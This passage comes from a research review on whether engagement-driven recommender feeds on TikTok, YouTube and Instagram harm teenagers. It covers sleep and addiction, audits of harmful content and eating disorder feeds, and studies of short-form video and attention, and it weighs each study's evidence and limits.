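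It does, however, weaken one of the companies' main defences. YouTube says it now aims for long-term value to the viewer, judged partly by whether people come back. In Kleinberg's model that would be a sound measure, because users who gained nothing from visiting would stop. But real users may also return out of habit or because their friends are there. TikTok's leaked formula also aimed at return visits, which suggests that the same number can easily measure either satisfaction or dependence.

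YouTube also uses surveys, which come closer than engagement to measuring what people want. So does asking people about individual posts, as Smitha Milli and colleagues did in an audit of Twitter. Allcott and colleagues suggest testing a product feature by asking whether users would want it if they had to decide in advance. People might choose better recommendations for tomorrow evening but decline autoplay, even if both added the same amount of viewing time.

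### From lost time to poor mental health

Forty-eight unwanted minutes a day are not in themselves an illness, but this wasted time could lead to one, most obviously through lost sleep. *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming* (Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues, 2024) comes from Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC), a large school survey of 11-, 13- and 15-year-olds that works with the World Health Organization's European office. It reports that teenagers in near-constant online contact sleep less and go to bed later than those in daily contact. Late scrolling would explain this, but teenagers also reach for their phones when they cannot sleep. Scrolling can also displace sport and time with friends, though the loss is presumably smaller if it displaces television.

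Maximising engagement may also harm young people through social comparison. A ranked feed can show a teenager the most engaging faces from a whole country instead of the ordinary faces of her classmates, and she may judge herself against them. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) gives this idea some indirect support. In one British survey of 10- to 15-year-olds, the link between social media use and satisfaction differed between girls and boys mainly for satisfaction with life overall and with appearance. But in another survey it differed for everything measured, including satisfaction with schoolwork, so comparing looks can hardly be the whole explanation.

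Distressing videos may do harm through repetition. A system that learns from watch time responds the same way whether a girl lingered on a video about despair because it helped her, upset her or described how she felt. Lingering brings more similar videos, as Jamie and colleagues found on TikTok, so a low mood could shape the feed, which could then prolong the mood. Orben and colleagues found that a fall in life satisfaction predicted slightly more social media use a year later, although they had no data on what people watched.

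Habit could make each of these effects last longer. Someone who has scrolled in bed every night for a month may keep doing it after whatever first kept her awake has passed.

### Are some ages more sensitive?

Adolescents may react more strongly than adults because they care a great deal about how their peers see them and are still developing the ability to plan and resist impulses. Orben and colleagues looked for signs of this in annual surveys of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21, collected between 2011 and 2018. They tested whether people who used social media more than they usually did in one year were less satisfied with their lives than usual the next year.

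For girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both at 19, social media use one standard deviation above a person's norm predicted life satisfaction about 0.1 standard deviations below their norm a year later. There was no clear link at other ages. The earlier window for girls roughly matches their earlier puberty.

Orben and colleagues estimated 22 such links, one for each sex at each age from 10 to 20. Seven were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and in all seven, heavier use went with lower satisfaction. It is therefore plausible that young people are more sensitive at some ages, though another sample could easily point to slightly different ages. The participants estimated their own use, and most of the data predate TikTok's arrival. Comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of lasting conditions such as a permanently troubled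 home, but a bad year at school could still both lower a girl's mood and make her use her phone more.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes social media addiction. The DSM-5 does recognise gambling disorder, so its editors accept that behaviour can be addictive without a drug. Many researchers prefer the term "problematic use" and measure it by questionnaire, so their results depend heavily on the threshold they set. In Allcott's experiment, 41% of the adults reported often or always having at least one sign that the researchers classed as severe addiction.

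The Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC) survey uses a stricter test of nine yes-or-no questions, including whether pupils have failed to cut down their social media use, neglected hobbies, lied about their use or argued with their parents over it. Boniel-Nissim and colleagues count six or more "yes" answers as problematic use. The share of pupils meeting that threshold rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022, when it was 13% among girls and 9% among boys. According to WHO's *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), almost 280,000 young people took part in the 2022 survey. National figures ranged from 5% in the Netherlands to 22% in Romania, a difference that may partly reflect how readily teenagers admit to these behaviours.

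Another 32% were in contact with people online almost all day without reaching the threshold. In the 2018 data, such teenagers reported more support from friends and classmates than any other group, and those who rarely went online had lower wellbeing than daily users. So heavy use can accompany a good social life. But HBSC measured contact with people, which could all be messaging, so its figures are weak evidence about teenagers who spend the same hours watching strangers' videos.

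*Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing* (Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues, 2026) used HBSC survey answers from 331,240 adolescents in 43 countries. In every country, adolescents with more symptoms of problematic use rated their lives lower. Each additional symptom was associated with a rating 0.19 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, even between pupils who used social media equally often. The link was strongest at ages 11 and 12. Gracia and colleagues do not treat the link as causal, and part of it probably comes from the questionnaire. One of the nine questions asks whether pupils often use social media to escape negative feelings, and unhappy pupils are more likely to say yes because they have more negative feelings.

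Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, tracked 4,285 American children from an average age of 10. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about compulsive use. One item, quoted in Columbia University's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, was "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more." About 40% of the children had high or rising scores for compulsive social media use.

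Compared with children whose scores stayed low, those whose scores rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour, and those whose scores peaked at a high level had 2.39 times the risk. Suicidal behaviour includes anything from preparations to attempts, and about 5% of all the children showed some by the fourth year. These figures imply a risk of roughly 3% or 4% in the low group and 7% or 8% in the others.

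Total screen time was not associated with any of the outcomes, and Columbia concluded in its headline that time mattered less than addiction. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers measured screen time at the start, when the children were about 10, and addictive use over the later years, much closer to the outcomes. The study therefore cannot show that four hours a day is harmless at 13.

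The study also does not prove that addictive use causes suicidal behaviour, as Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* acknowledges. A child who is already in distress may turn to a phone compulsively for relief. High scores for video games were also associated with suicidal behaviour, so the association is not specific to social media feeds. The findings are still useful to a parent or doctor, because difficulty in stopping appears to be a better warning sign than total screen time at age 10.

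Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think people use the word "addiction" too freely. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) describes their two studies of American adults. In one, 18% of the 380 participants believed they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% met the criteria. In the other, the researchers asked half of the 824 participants to reflect on their addiction before answering questions about their use. Those participants felt less in control and more guilty than the rest.

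Anderson and Wood regard most heavy use as habit, which people can weaken by turning off notifications or putting the phone out of sight. If they are right, telling teenagers that they are addicts could make it harder for them to stop. But a habit can still take up hours that a person would rather have spent on something else, so their finding does little to weaken the argument that maximising engagement can harm users. Their participants were also 44 years old on average, so the finding may not apply to teenagers. Esther Rincón, a psychologist who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, said that patients rarely come in complaining of an Instagram addiction, but she also described serious cases among children and adolescents, with school failure and family conflict.

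## Do recommender systems steer vulnerable teenagers towards harmful content?

The concern extends beyond lost time to what the ranking shows teenagers. Many parents and campaigners fear that if a girl lingers on one sad video, the feed will show her ten more, and then darker ones. People call this a rabbit hole. Strictly, the term means the repeated recommendation of more and more content of one kind after a user has shown interest in it, which researchers can check for by counting videos. The popular idea also holds that the content becomes more extreme and that it makes the viewer ill. A feed could fill with videos about depression without becoming more extreme or making the viewer ill, so each claim needs its own evidence.

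### Three kinds of audit

An algorithm audit tests a recommender system from outside, most often with automated accounts. Researchers can give these accounts the same behaviour but different declared ages. If the videos differ by declared age across enough accounts, the age setting is the likely reason. But automated accounts don't get bored or upset as teenagers do, and platforms try to ban them.

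In other audits, people scroll by hand. They can tell a joke from a threat more reliably than software can, but the work is slow, so these audits usually involve few accounts. A third method uses viewing histories donated by real users. These show what people received, but a feed full of dieting videos might reflect the system's recommendations, the user's own choices or both. All three methods measure exposure, so showing harm requires further evidence about the viewers' health.

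### Early tests and Amnesty's findings

Journalists and campaigners ran the best-known early tests. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used automated accounts to show how strongly TikTok responds to watch time. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that simulated teenage accounts on TikTok received suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content within 8 minutes (recounted in Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, 2025). These times are alarming, but they do not show whether similar videos kept following, as they would in a rabbit hole.

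In 2023 Amnesty International set up 40 TikTok accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos on accounts that showed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, according to Eltaher and colleagues. Amnesty also studied escalation in its 2025 research. Dittmer (2026), writing from within Amnesty in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, reports that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Some of those videos expressed suicidal thoughts.

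Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that TikTok's feed had normalized and worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm. Their testimony makes the danger plausible, but nobody can know how those teenagers would have fared with a different feed.

TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, citing its content rules and user tools. When the European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion in November 2026, a TikTok representative called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users had "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

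### When a user asks for help

In January 2026, Jamie and colleagues ran an audit to find out whether TikTok would treat accounts that expressed distress differently from accounts that sought help. Half of their 30 accounts began by searching for phrases that expressed distress, and the other half searched for help or advice. The accounts received 8,727 videos in a week. The audit gives some idea of how much control a user has without changing any settings.

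It made little difference to the amount of mental health content. In both groups, the share of mental health videos in the feeds of accounts that lingered levelled off at about 45% after several days. This was a rabbit hole in the strict sense, but mental health videos remained less than half of the feed.

The search affected the mix of videos. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched in distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while those that had searched for help received more supportive ones. Both groups kept receiving harmful videos. Accounts that skipped the topic still received a few mental health videos, and roughly the same proportion of these were harmful.

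The "potentially harmful" category was broad. Its largest groups were "toxic positivity", which urges people to be cheerful whatever they feel, and videos that encourage viewers to diagnose themselves. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common. A language model classified the videos, and it agreed only moderately with a human on 100 of them. On a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms, it scored 77% at recognising mental health content and about 64% at identifying which of it was harmful. The evidence that lingering on a topic fills a feed with it is therefore stronger than the evidence about how dangerous the videos are.

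### Does a declared age of 13 protect anyone?

TikTok and Instagram say they restrict what minors see. Eltaher and colleagues compared what TikTok, YouTube and Instagram showed to accounts with a declared age of 13 or 18. The researchers ran the accounts by hand, watched most videos for about 20 seconds, liked nothing and judged 3,000 videos in all. On YouTube, 15% of the videos were harmful for the 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled, compared with 8% for the 18-year-old ones. On TikTok the figures were 7.8% and 5.7%. The first harmful video appeared on the younger YouTube accounts after about three minutes.

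These results suggest that platforms protect children less than adults, which would be a serious failure, though the TikTok gap is small enough to have arisen by chance with this many videos. The YouTube accounts used the least restrictive parental settings, and none of the harmful videos YouTube showed to younger accounts that only scrolled was highly severe. The researchers' low-severity category included a comedian's jokes about revolution and a parody of a controversial podcaster.

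Linda Xue and colleagues asked the same question with more accounts. They ran 20 automated accounts in Italy, 10 with a declared age of 13 and 10 with a declared age just above 18, and collected more than 7,000 TikTok videos over four days. A language model judged from each video's description whether the video was harmful. It classed 2.3% of the videos as harmful in the median 13-year-old account and 3.4% in the median adult account. But in two of the younger accounts the share was about 14% and 25%. With that much variation between accounts that behave alike, a study with one or two accounts of each age could easily find a large difference that age did not cause.

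The researchers concluded that TikTok may not treat the two age groups very differently, but their own check casts some doubt on this. Three people labelled 100 of the videos, half of them from searches, and judged 15 of the 50 from younger accounts harmful, compared with 26 of the 50 from adult accounts. Only 59% of the videos that the language model had flagged were harmful by the human labels. TikTok may therefore filter more for teenagers than the model could detect. However, the filters were patchy. TikTok blocked one search term for the younger accounts in English but allowed its Italian equivalent.

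In China, Zhou and colleagues also found that declared age made almost no difference to the ordinary feeds of Douyin and Kwai. But in Youth Mode, a restricted version of each app, their software found no harmful videos among the 8,551 it collected. Only 42% of the 12- and 13-year-olds they surveyed used Youth Mode, and 31% of the 16- and 17-year-olds. Most of those who didn't use it considered it unnecessary or dull.

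### What counts as harmful

How broadly an audit defines harmful content can change its result more than which platform it examines. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube recommended to 396 test profiles in April and May 2023. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health.

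Human coders marked videos as "problematic" if they were unsuitable for children under 13, and as "mentally distressing" if, for example, they implied that something was wrong with the viewer. Among the 1,676 videos with usable captions, at least one coder marked 39% as problematic and 50% as distressing. Yet the average distress rating was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means that every coder agreed the video was distressing. The distressing videos included frightening animals, celebrity news and luxury lifestyles, and only about one in eight belonged to the mental health group.

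Zhou and colleagues defined harmful content more narrowly, using Chinese rules for protecting minors. A trained classifier flagged 6.1% of 168,165 videos from ordinary feeds. More than half of the flagged videos contained sexualised images of minors, 17% showed life-threatening stunts, and 4% showed self-injury or extreme body modification. In tests, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless videos. If that rate applied to real feeds, more than half of the flagged videos would be false alarms. The error rate on real feeds was probably lower, since the classifier flagged fewer than 3% of videos in some of them, but the true share of harmful videos is still probably below 6.1%.

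| Audit | Who judged the videos | What counted as harmful | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | Researchers | Broad list, including mild or satirical content | 8% on TikTok and 15% on YouTube, scrolling at declared age 13 |
| Linda Xue and colleagues | Language model, from descriptions | TikTok's own rules on youth safety | 2% in the median 13-year-old account |
| Haoning Xue and colleagues | Coders, with one mark enough | Unsuitable for under-13s, or distressing | 39% and 50% of captioned videos |
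| Zhou and colleagues | Trained classifier | Risks to minors under Chinese rules | 6% |

A claim such as "half of what teenagers see is harmful" therefore means little without a definition of "harmful". The shares in the table also come from different countries and years, so readers cannot use them to rank the platforms by safety.

Two of these studies also suggest that popularity alone doesn't explain why platforms promote harmful content. Haoning Xue and colleagues found that distressing videos had fewer views and likes than others, and the Douyin study found that harmful videos received half as many likes as harmless ones. Personalised ranking can still promote videos that are unpopular overall. If a few people watch dieting videos for much longer than the average user does, a system that predicts each person's watch time will recommend those videos to them.

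### The feeds of people with eating disorders

Australian researchers found roughly this pattern in real users' feeds. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 people without. According to results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the first group's feeds contained 146% more videos about appearance, 335% more about dieting, 142% more about exercise and 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which promote eating disorders. People with more severe symptoms had feeds that leaned further towards these topics.

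An increase of 4,343% means about 44 times as many such videos, but how many that is depends on how rare they are in ordinary feeds. If they made up one in 10,000 videos in an ordinary feed, they would make up about 44 in 10,000, or less than half a percent, in the feeds of people with eating disorders. Even that could be too many for someone recovering from anorexia.

The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so the difference was in what they saw. In a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like or otherwise actively engage with dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them. They suggest that passive signs of interest, such as watch time, explain this gap.

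These findings are good evidence that TikTok amplifies an existing interest. They are much weaker evidence that TikTok causes eating disorders, because the people in the first group were already ill when the researchers collected their data. Someone with anorexia may watch dieting videos for longer because of her illness, and her feed would then fill with them even if they had no effect on her. The videos might also have helped to cause the illness, or might be prolonging it. A single month of data would look the same in each case. The link with severity has the same problem, since sicker people may watch these videos for longer.

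Following people over time could help to separate these possibilities, but the studies so far are small. The review describes a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months, which found no effect of TikTok use on body image in either direction but was too small to rule one out. Another study, of 252 female undergraduates, found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets. That suggests disordered eating influences what the feed shows, though the analysis didn't separate differences between people from changes within each person.

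### Support and harm in the same feed

Some users find help in eating disorder videos, so removing the whole topic from a platform would also take away that help. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, a British study published in 2025, is based on interviews with 17 people aged 18 to 25 about eating disorder content on TikTok. Participants said that after watching one video they couldn't escape similar ones, but they also valued videos of people with eating disorders who had full lives outside their illness. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people with eating disorders* describes interviews with 31 British adults, who reported a similar mixture of support and repetitive videos about bodies.

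Recovery content is hard to separate from content that promotes eating disorders. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found elements that promote eating disorders, such as weight comparisons, in half of them. They also analysed the feeds of 42 patients aged 16 to 38, apparently the same group as in the 2024 study. Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos that promote eating disorders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for how much each person watched.

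This is probably because both kinds of video hold the same people's attention, so a system that matches users to videos by behaviour recommends one kind to people who watch the other. The help-seeking accounts on TikTok may have received harmful videos for the same reason. A teenager who watches recovery stories to get better can therefore cause her feed to show her harmful videos.

Even so, the researchers found no clear link between the amount of recovery content and either better or worse symptoms. With only 42 patients, they could easily have missed a small or moderate link. The patients' average age was 22, so the results may not apply to younger teenagers.

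### How long an audit stays true

Audits of TikTok also become outdated quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier studies of how the app personalises its feed. The work took about nine person-months over five months. One study's code was incomplete and another's was no longer available. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages, added more advertisements and live streams, and become better at detecting bots. It banned five of their accounts during the work and 15 afterwards.

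The 2025 finding that watch time is now the main influence on the feed comes from this work. However, when Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the likes and follows were missing for most of them. Likes were also missing for ordinary users who liked videos on the website instead of in the app. The software's likes and follows may therefore have had no effect, which would make watch time look more important by comparison. Jamie's accounts avoided this problem because they relied on watch time alone.

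Chance plays a large part as well. The feeds of two accounts with identical behaviour were only about 10% alike, measured by their hashtags, compared with 35% in the earlier study. The choice of measure also affected the results, as feeds in different countries had almost nothing in common by a strict measure but were about 65% alike by a lenient one.

Mosnar's team studied personalisation in general and did not look for harmful content, so their work does not refute the audits that did. But it does mean that an exact percentage from one week in one country should be given little weight. There is stronger evidence that watching one kind of content for longer leads to more of it being recommended, because researchers using different methods have found this in different years.

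Feeds can also change because a government intervenes. In July 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that harmful videos made up 13% to 15% of the feeds of two simulated teenagers. After a Chinese crackdown that September, the share fell to about 3%, and it was still 3% to 4% in December. The study followed only two accounts, but the fall was similar in both. An audit from July would have been badly out of date by October, and the platforms were evidently able to show teenagers much less of this material.

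### From a scripted account to a teenager

Most teenagers have more mixed tastes than a scripted account simulates, so their feeds would probably fill with sad videos more slowly. But a depressed teenager scrolling at two in the morning could behave much like the script, and she is the person these audits are meant to represent. We can't learn from test accounts how many teenagers use TikTok like that.

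Harmful videos in real feeds do not affect every viewer in the same way. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 683 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that about half of the 14- and 15-year-olds had seen life-threatening stunts. Most of that age group said such content rarely or never made them uncomfortable. The researchers suspect that teenagers have come to see it as normal, though many may just not mind it. Across all ages, about two thirds reported little effect on their emotions, values or behaviour, while one third reported strong effects on their emotions and values.

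Experiments offer more direct evidence of harm, at least in the short term. In *#ForYou?*, a 2024 online experiment, women who briefly watched TikTok videos that promote anorexia felt worse about their bodies afterwards. The researchers chose the videos themselves and do not know how long the effect lasted. A feed could show similar videos every night, which might strengthen the effect or get viewers used to them. To find out, researchers would need to collect the real feeds of a large group of teenagers over months or years and record whether each teenager's symptoms worsen before or after their feed changes.

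## Does short-form video weaken attention?

The pace of feeds might also affect teenagers, whatever the videos contain. A girl watching 20-second clips changes subject about three times a minute, and many parents and teachers fear that this will make it harder for her to follow a lesson or read a book. The clips may disrupt her concentration only while she watches and for a short time afterwards, or years of watching may weaken it even when her phone is in another room. A lasting change would be much more serious, but it is also much harder to test for.

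### Four meanings of "attention"

Researchers use the word "attention" for several abilities, and a teenager can be good at one and poor at another. Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task. In one common test, the gradual onset continuous performance task (gradCPT), participants watch a series of pictures for about five minutes. They press a key whenever they see a city, which is 90% of the time, and hold back when they see a mountain. Their score is

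d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of cities for which they press the key, F is the share of mountains for which they press it by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 25% of mountains scores about 2.7. If she cuts her mistakes on mountains to 20%, her score rises to about 2.9.

Inhibitory control is the ability to stop oneself from acting on an impulse. It overlaps with sustained attention, and the gradCPT tests both, because participants must hold back from pressing a button when they see a mountain. Many researchers measure inhibitory control with questionnaires instead.

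Task switching means moving from one activity to another and back. Psychologists measure how much slower or less accurate people are just after a switch. They also test prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned, such as handing in a form after lunch.

Most parents worry about everyday inattention, such as unfinished homework, lost belongings or a child who doesn't seem to listen. Researchers measure it by asking parents or the young people themselves to rate how often such things happen. These ratings cover months of ordinary life, unlike a five-minute test, but they depend on who does the rating. Inattention is also one of the two groups of symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), alongside hyperactive and impulsive behaviour.

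### What 71 studies found

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short-form video more tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and inhibitory control (r = −0.41). The link with mental health was weaker (r = −0.21). At r = −0.38, about 62% of the heavier users and 38% of the lighter ones would fall in the lower half for attention.

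The psychologist Jonathan Haidt responded by writing of "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". But the review's results on attention and other mental abilities come from only 14 of the studies. Brown (2025) notes in *Study*, a critical article for the magazine Reason, that all 14 were conducted in China. According to Silicon Canals, most of them relied on people's ratings of their own attention and self-control. The headline correlations therefore largely concern how Chinese users judge their own concentration.

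The link was also much stronger when researchers measured compulsive use than when they measured time spent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, a review of 58 studies with 96,676 participants, but their review did not cover attention. In the table, a higher number means a stronger link with a worse outcome.

| How researchers measured use | Poorer cognition (Nguyen) | Poorer mental health (Nguyen) | Depression (Tang) | Anxiety (Tang) |
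|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent (Tang: time or frequency) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Compulsive or problematic use | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Nguyen's figure of 0.10 for time spent and mental health was not statistically significant. Tang's figure of 0.09 for depression was barely significant, and stopped being so when the researchers left out any one of several studies. Tang and colleagues call the link between routine use and lower anxiety significant, but their own estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The two reviews also don't independently confirm each other, because they probably share many studies. Tang's covers 55 studies from China, and nearly three quarters of Nguyen's studies come from Asia.

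### Why compulsive use correlates so strongly

Overlap between the questionnaires may be part of the explanation. Scales of problematic use include questions about failed attempts to cut down, and scales of self-control include questions about similar failures in the rest of life. Someone who generally finds it hard to stop, whether snacking, arguing or scrolling, will score badly on both.

This overlap could produce a large correlation by itself. Suppose half of the variation in compulsive-use scores reflects a general difficulty in stopping, and the other half is unrelated to self-control. The scores would correlate with that general difficulty at √0.5, or 0.71. If a self-control questionnaire correlates with the same difficulty at 0.6, the two questionnaires would correlate at 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.42, even if watching videos has no effect on anyone's self-control. If the overlap were a tenth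 of the variation, the correlation would be 0.19.

ADHD symptoms may overlap with several aspects of problematic social media use. *The association between ADHD symptoms and different dimensions of problematic use* is based on a survey of 3,568 Norwegian students with an average age of 17. Those with more symptoms were more likely to feel that they overused social media, to feel obliged to keep up with it, and to worry about it. These associations remained after the researchers accounted for depression.

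Brown argues that if short videos damaged attention, the damage should increase with the hours watched, so the weak correlation with time is evidence against it. It is some evidence, but people report their hours inaccurately, and such errors weaken a correlation. If reported hours correlated with actual hours at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20. Some of the gap between the correlations for time and compulsion may therefore come from inaccurate reports of time.

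Better measures of both use and attention would help separate these explanations. *Use it or Lose it*, a study of 385 people, comes closer by comparing objective and self-reported use of short videos with both a response task and self-rated attention. Three of the four combinations showed a significant link, so the overlap between questionnaires is unlikely to fully explain the results.

Brain measurements also differ between groups of users. Nguyen and colleagues cite Walla and Zheng (2024), who found that heavy users of short videos had a weaker P300, an electrical brain response to noticing something relevant to a task. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental*, describes brain scans in which students with high scores for short-video addiction had more grey matter in regions involved in reward and emotion. These measurements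 don't rely on self-report, but researchers who scan people only once can't tell whether the differences came before or after the heavy viewing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that watching short videos might weaken attention. People who get used to fast, stimulating clips may find slower activities dull, and may learn from the quick rewards to leave anything that isn't immediately interesting. This is plausible, but people who already found books dull would also be drawn to fast clips. Only about 10% of the studies accounted for general social media use, so most also can't separate short videos from the rest of what people do on their phones.

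### Following children over time

If short videos weaken attention, children who watch more of them should become less attentive in later years. But children may also watch more because they are already inattentive. Thorell, Burén and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms*, reviewed 28 studies that followed children over time. They found that digital media use was associated with later ADHD symptoms, and that ADHD symptoms were associated with later digital media use.

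Two newer analyses use the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed thousands of American children from age 9 or 10. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) describes one by Nivins, Klingberg and colleagues, who followed 8,324 children for four years. The children reported how much time they spent on social media, television and video games, and their parents rated their attention. Average time on social media rose from about 30 minutes a day at age 9 to 2.5 hours at 13.

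Children who spent a lot of time on social media gradually became less attentive, according to their parents. There was no such link for television or games, which makes it less likely that the result arose because inattentive children prefer screens of every kind. Family background and genetic risk of ADHD did not explain the result. If inattention were driving the link, children who were already inattentive would have increased their social media use, but they did not. Something else that changed over the same years could still have caused the link.

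The effect was small for each child, but Klingberg and Sauce (2026), in *Social media, not gaming, tied to rising attention problems in teens*, discuss a hypothetical 30% rise in ADHD diagnoses. If 5% of children were above the diagnostic cut-off, every child's score would have to rise by about 0.13 SD to bring that share to 6.5%. This calculation treats a diagnosis as a score on one scale, but doctors also consider hyperactive and impulsive behaviour, which did not increase in the study.

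Jason Nagata and colleagues (2026) looked at problematic use instead of time, in five years of data on 11,286 participants. Like Orben and colleagues, they compared each teenager with themselves, testing whether a year of more trouble than usual controlling social media use was followed by a year of more ADHD symptoms. HealthDay's *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* (2026) reports that this happened between the ages of 14 and 16, with a coefficient of 0.08 in both pairs of years. If the coefficient is in standard deviations (SD), as is usual, a rise of 1 SD in problematic use predicts a rise of 0.08 SD in symptoms. On a scale with an SD of 15, that is 1.2 points.

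ADHD symptoms also predicted more problematic use a year later, but only between the ages of 14 and 15. Each may therefore influence the other, though problematic use predicted symptoms somewhat more consistently than the reverse. The link was clearer in boys, and epocrates' *Compulsive social media use may worsen ADHD symptoms* (2026) reports no significant link over time in girls.

More seriously, the link disappeared when the teenagers rated their own symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD*. Parents may notice lapses that their children miss, but a parent who often sees a son staring at his phone may also conclude that his concentration has worsened when it hasn't. HealthDay notes that one of the researchers has served as an expert witness in lawsuits over social media. That is no reason to reject the result, but the small effect and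 the disagreement between parents and teenagers are reasons for caution.

An earlier study, *Screen time, impulsivity, neuropsychological functions*, found that social media was the most robust predictor of later ADHD symptoms in adolescents among the kinds of screen use it covered. Adolescents who used more social media also did worse on measures of inhibitory control in the same year, but not in later years. The researchers consider their results consistent with a causal effect. However, if social media use gradually weakened inhibitory control, we would expect it to predict worse control in later years too.

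None of these studies isolates short-form video. Social media in the Karolinska study included Messenger, and Klingberg suspects that messages and notifications are what distract children. In that case, the harm would not depend on a recommender system. For *Short-Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues (2025) surveyed the guardians of Thai schoolchildren about short videos specifically. Children who watched more were less attentive. But the researchers surveyed the guardians only once, and some of the children were patients, so the survey cannot show whether the viewing or the inattention came first.

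### Interrupting people with videos

Experiments can show that short videos interfere with what a person is trying to do. Chiossi and colleagues tested how well people remembered a planned action after a break on TikTok. According to *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), they found that the rapid changes of context in short videos significantly impaired people's ability to remember and carry out their intentions. Those intentions can include the plan to stop watching. A boy who opens TikTok for five minutes before starting his homework may forget the homework partly because of the videos.

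This is evidence of an effect on prospective memory around the time of viewing, but it doesn't show that the boy will be more forgetful the next morning. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Nguyen's review also cites, looked for a longer-lasting effect on sustained attention. People who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention in a one-time comparison, but watching short videos produced no significant change in a long-term experiment. This result does not rule out a small effect, but it suggests that the correlation exaggerates any effect of watching.

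Phones can also distract people who aren't watching anything on them. Earlier laboratory experiments found that people do worse on demanding tasks when they hear notifications. Some also found that merely having a phone in sight makes people do worse. Other researchers have not always reproduced this, but reviews that combine the experiments find a small effect.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

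Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users with an average age of 32 and used an app to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. The researchers randomly assigned 242 people to start at once and 225 to wait two weeks as a comparison group.

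In the group that started the block immediately, average phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. That group's score on the gradCPT rose from 2.75 to 2.91, while the waiting group's fell from 2.85 to 2.81. When the waiting group later blocked the internet too, its score rose to 3.00. Practice at the test is unlikely to explain these gains, because the waiting group did not improve until its block began.

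Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to reversing ten years of ageing, or to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. On the test, this is roughly the change from wrongly pressing the key for 25% of the mountains to 20%. In the first two weeks, 59% of the people with blocked phones improved, compared with 46% of those waiting, a difference that could be due to chance.

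Mental health improved more than attention. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group's average rose from 4.58 to 5.22, while the waiting group's rose from 4.45 to 4.49. The researchers reported an effect size of 0.57, which they calculated by dividing the change by the standard deviation of people's changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of people's scores at the start instead gives roughly 0.4 for mental health and about 0.2 for attention. People with blocked phones also reported a better mood in text-message surveys, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 6.0. They spent more time with others in person, exercising and outdoors, and slept slightly more. These changes helped explain the gains in mental health but not the gain in attention.

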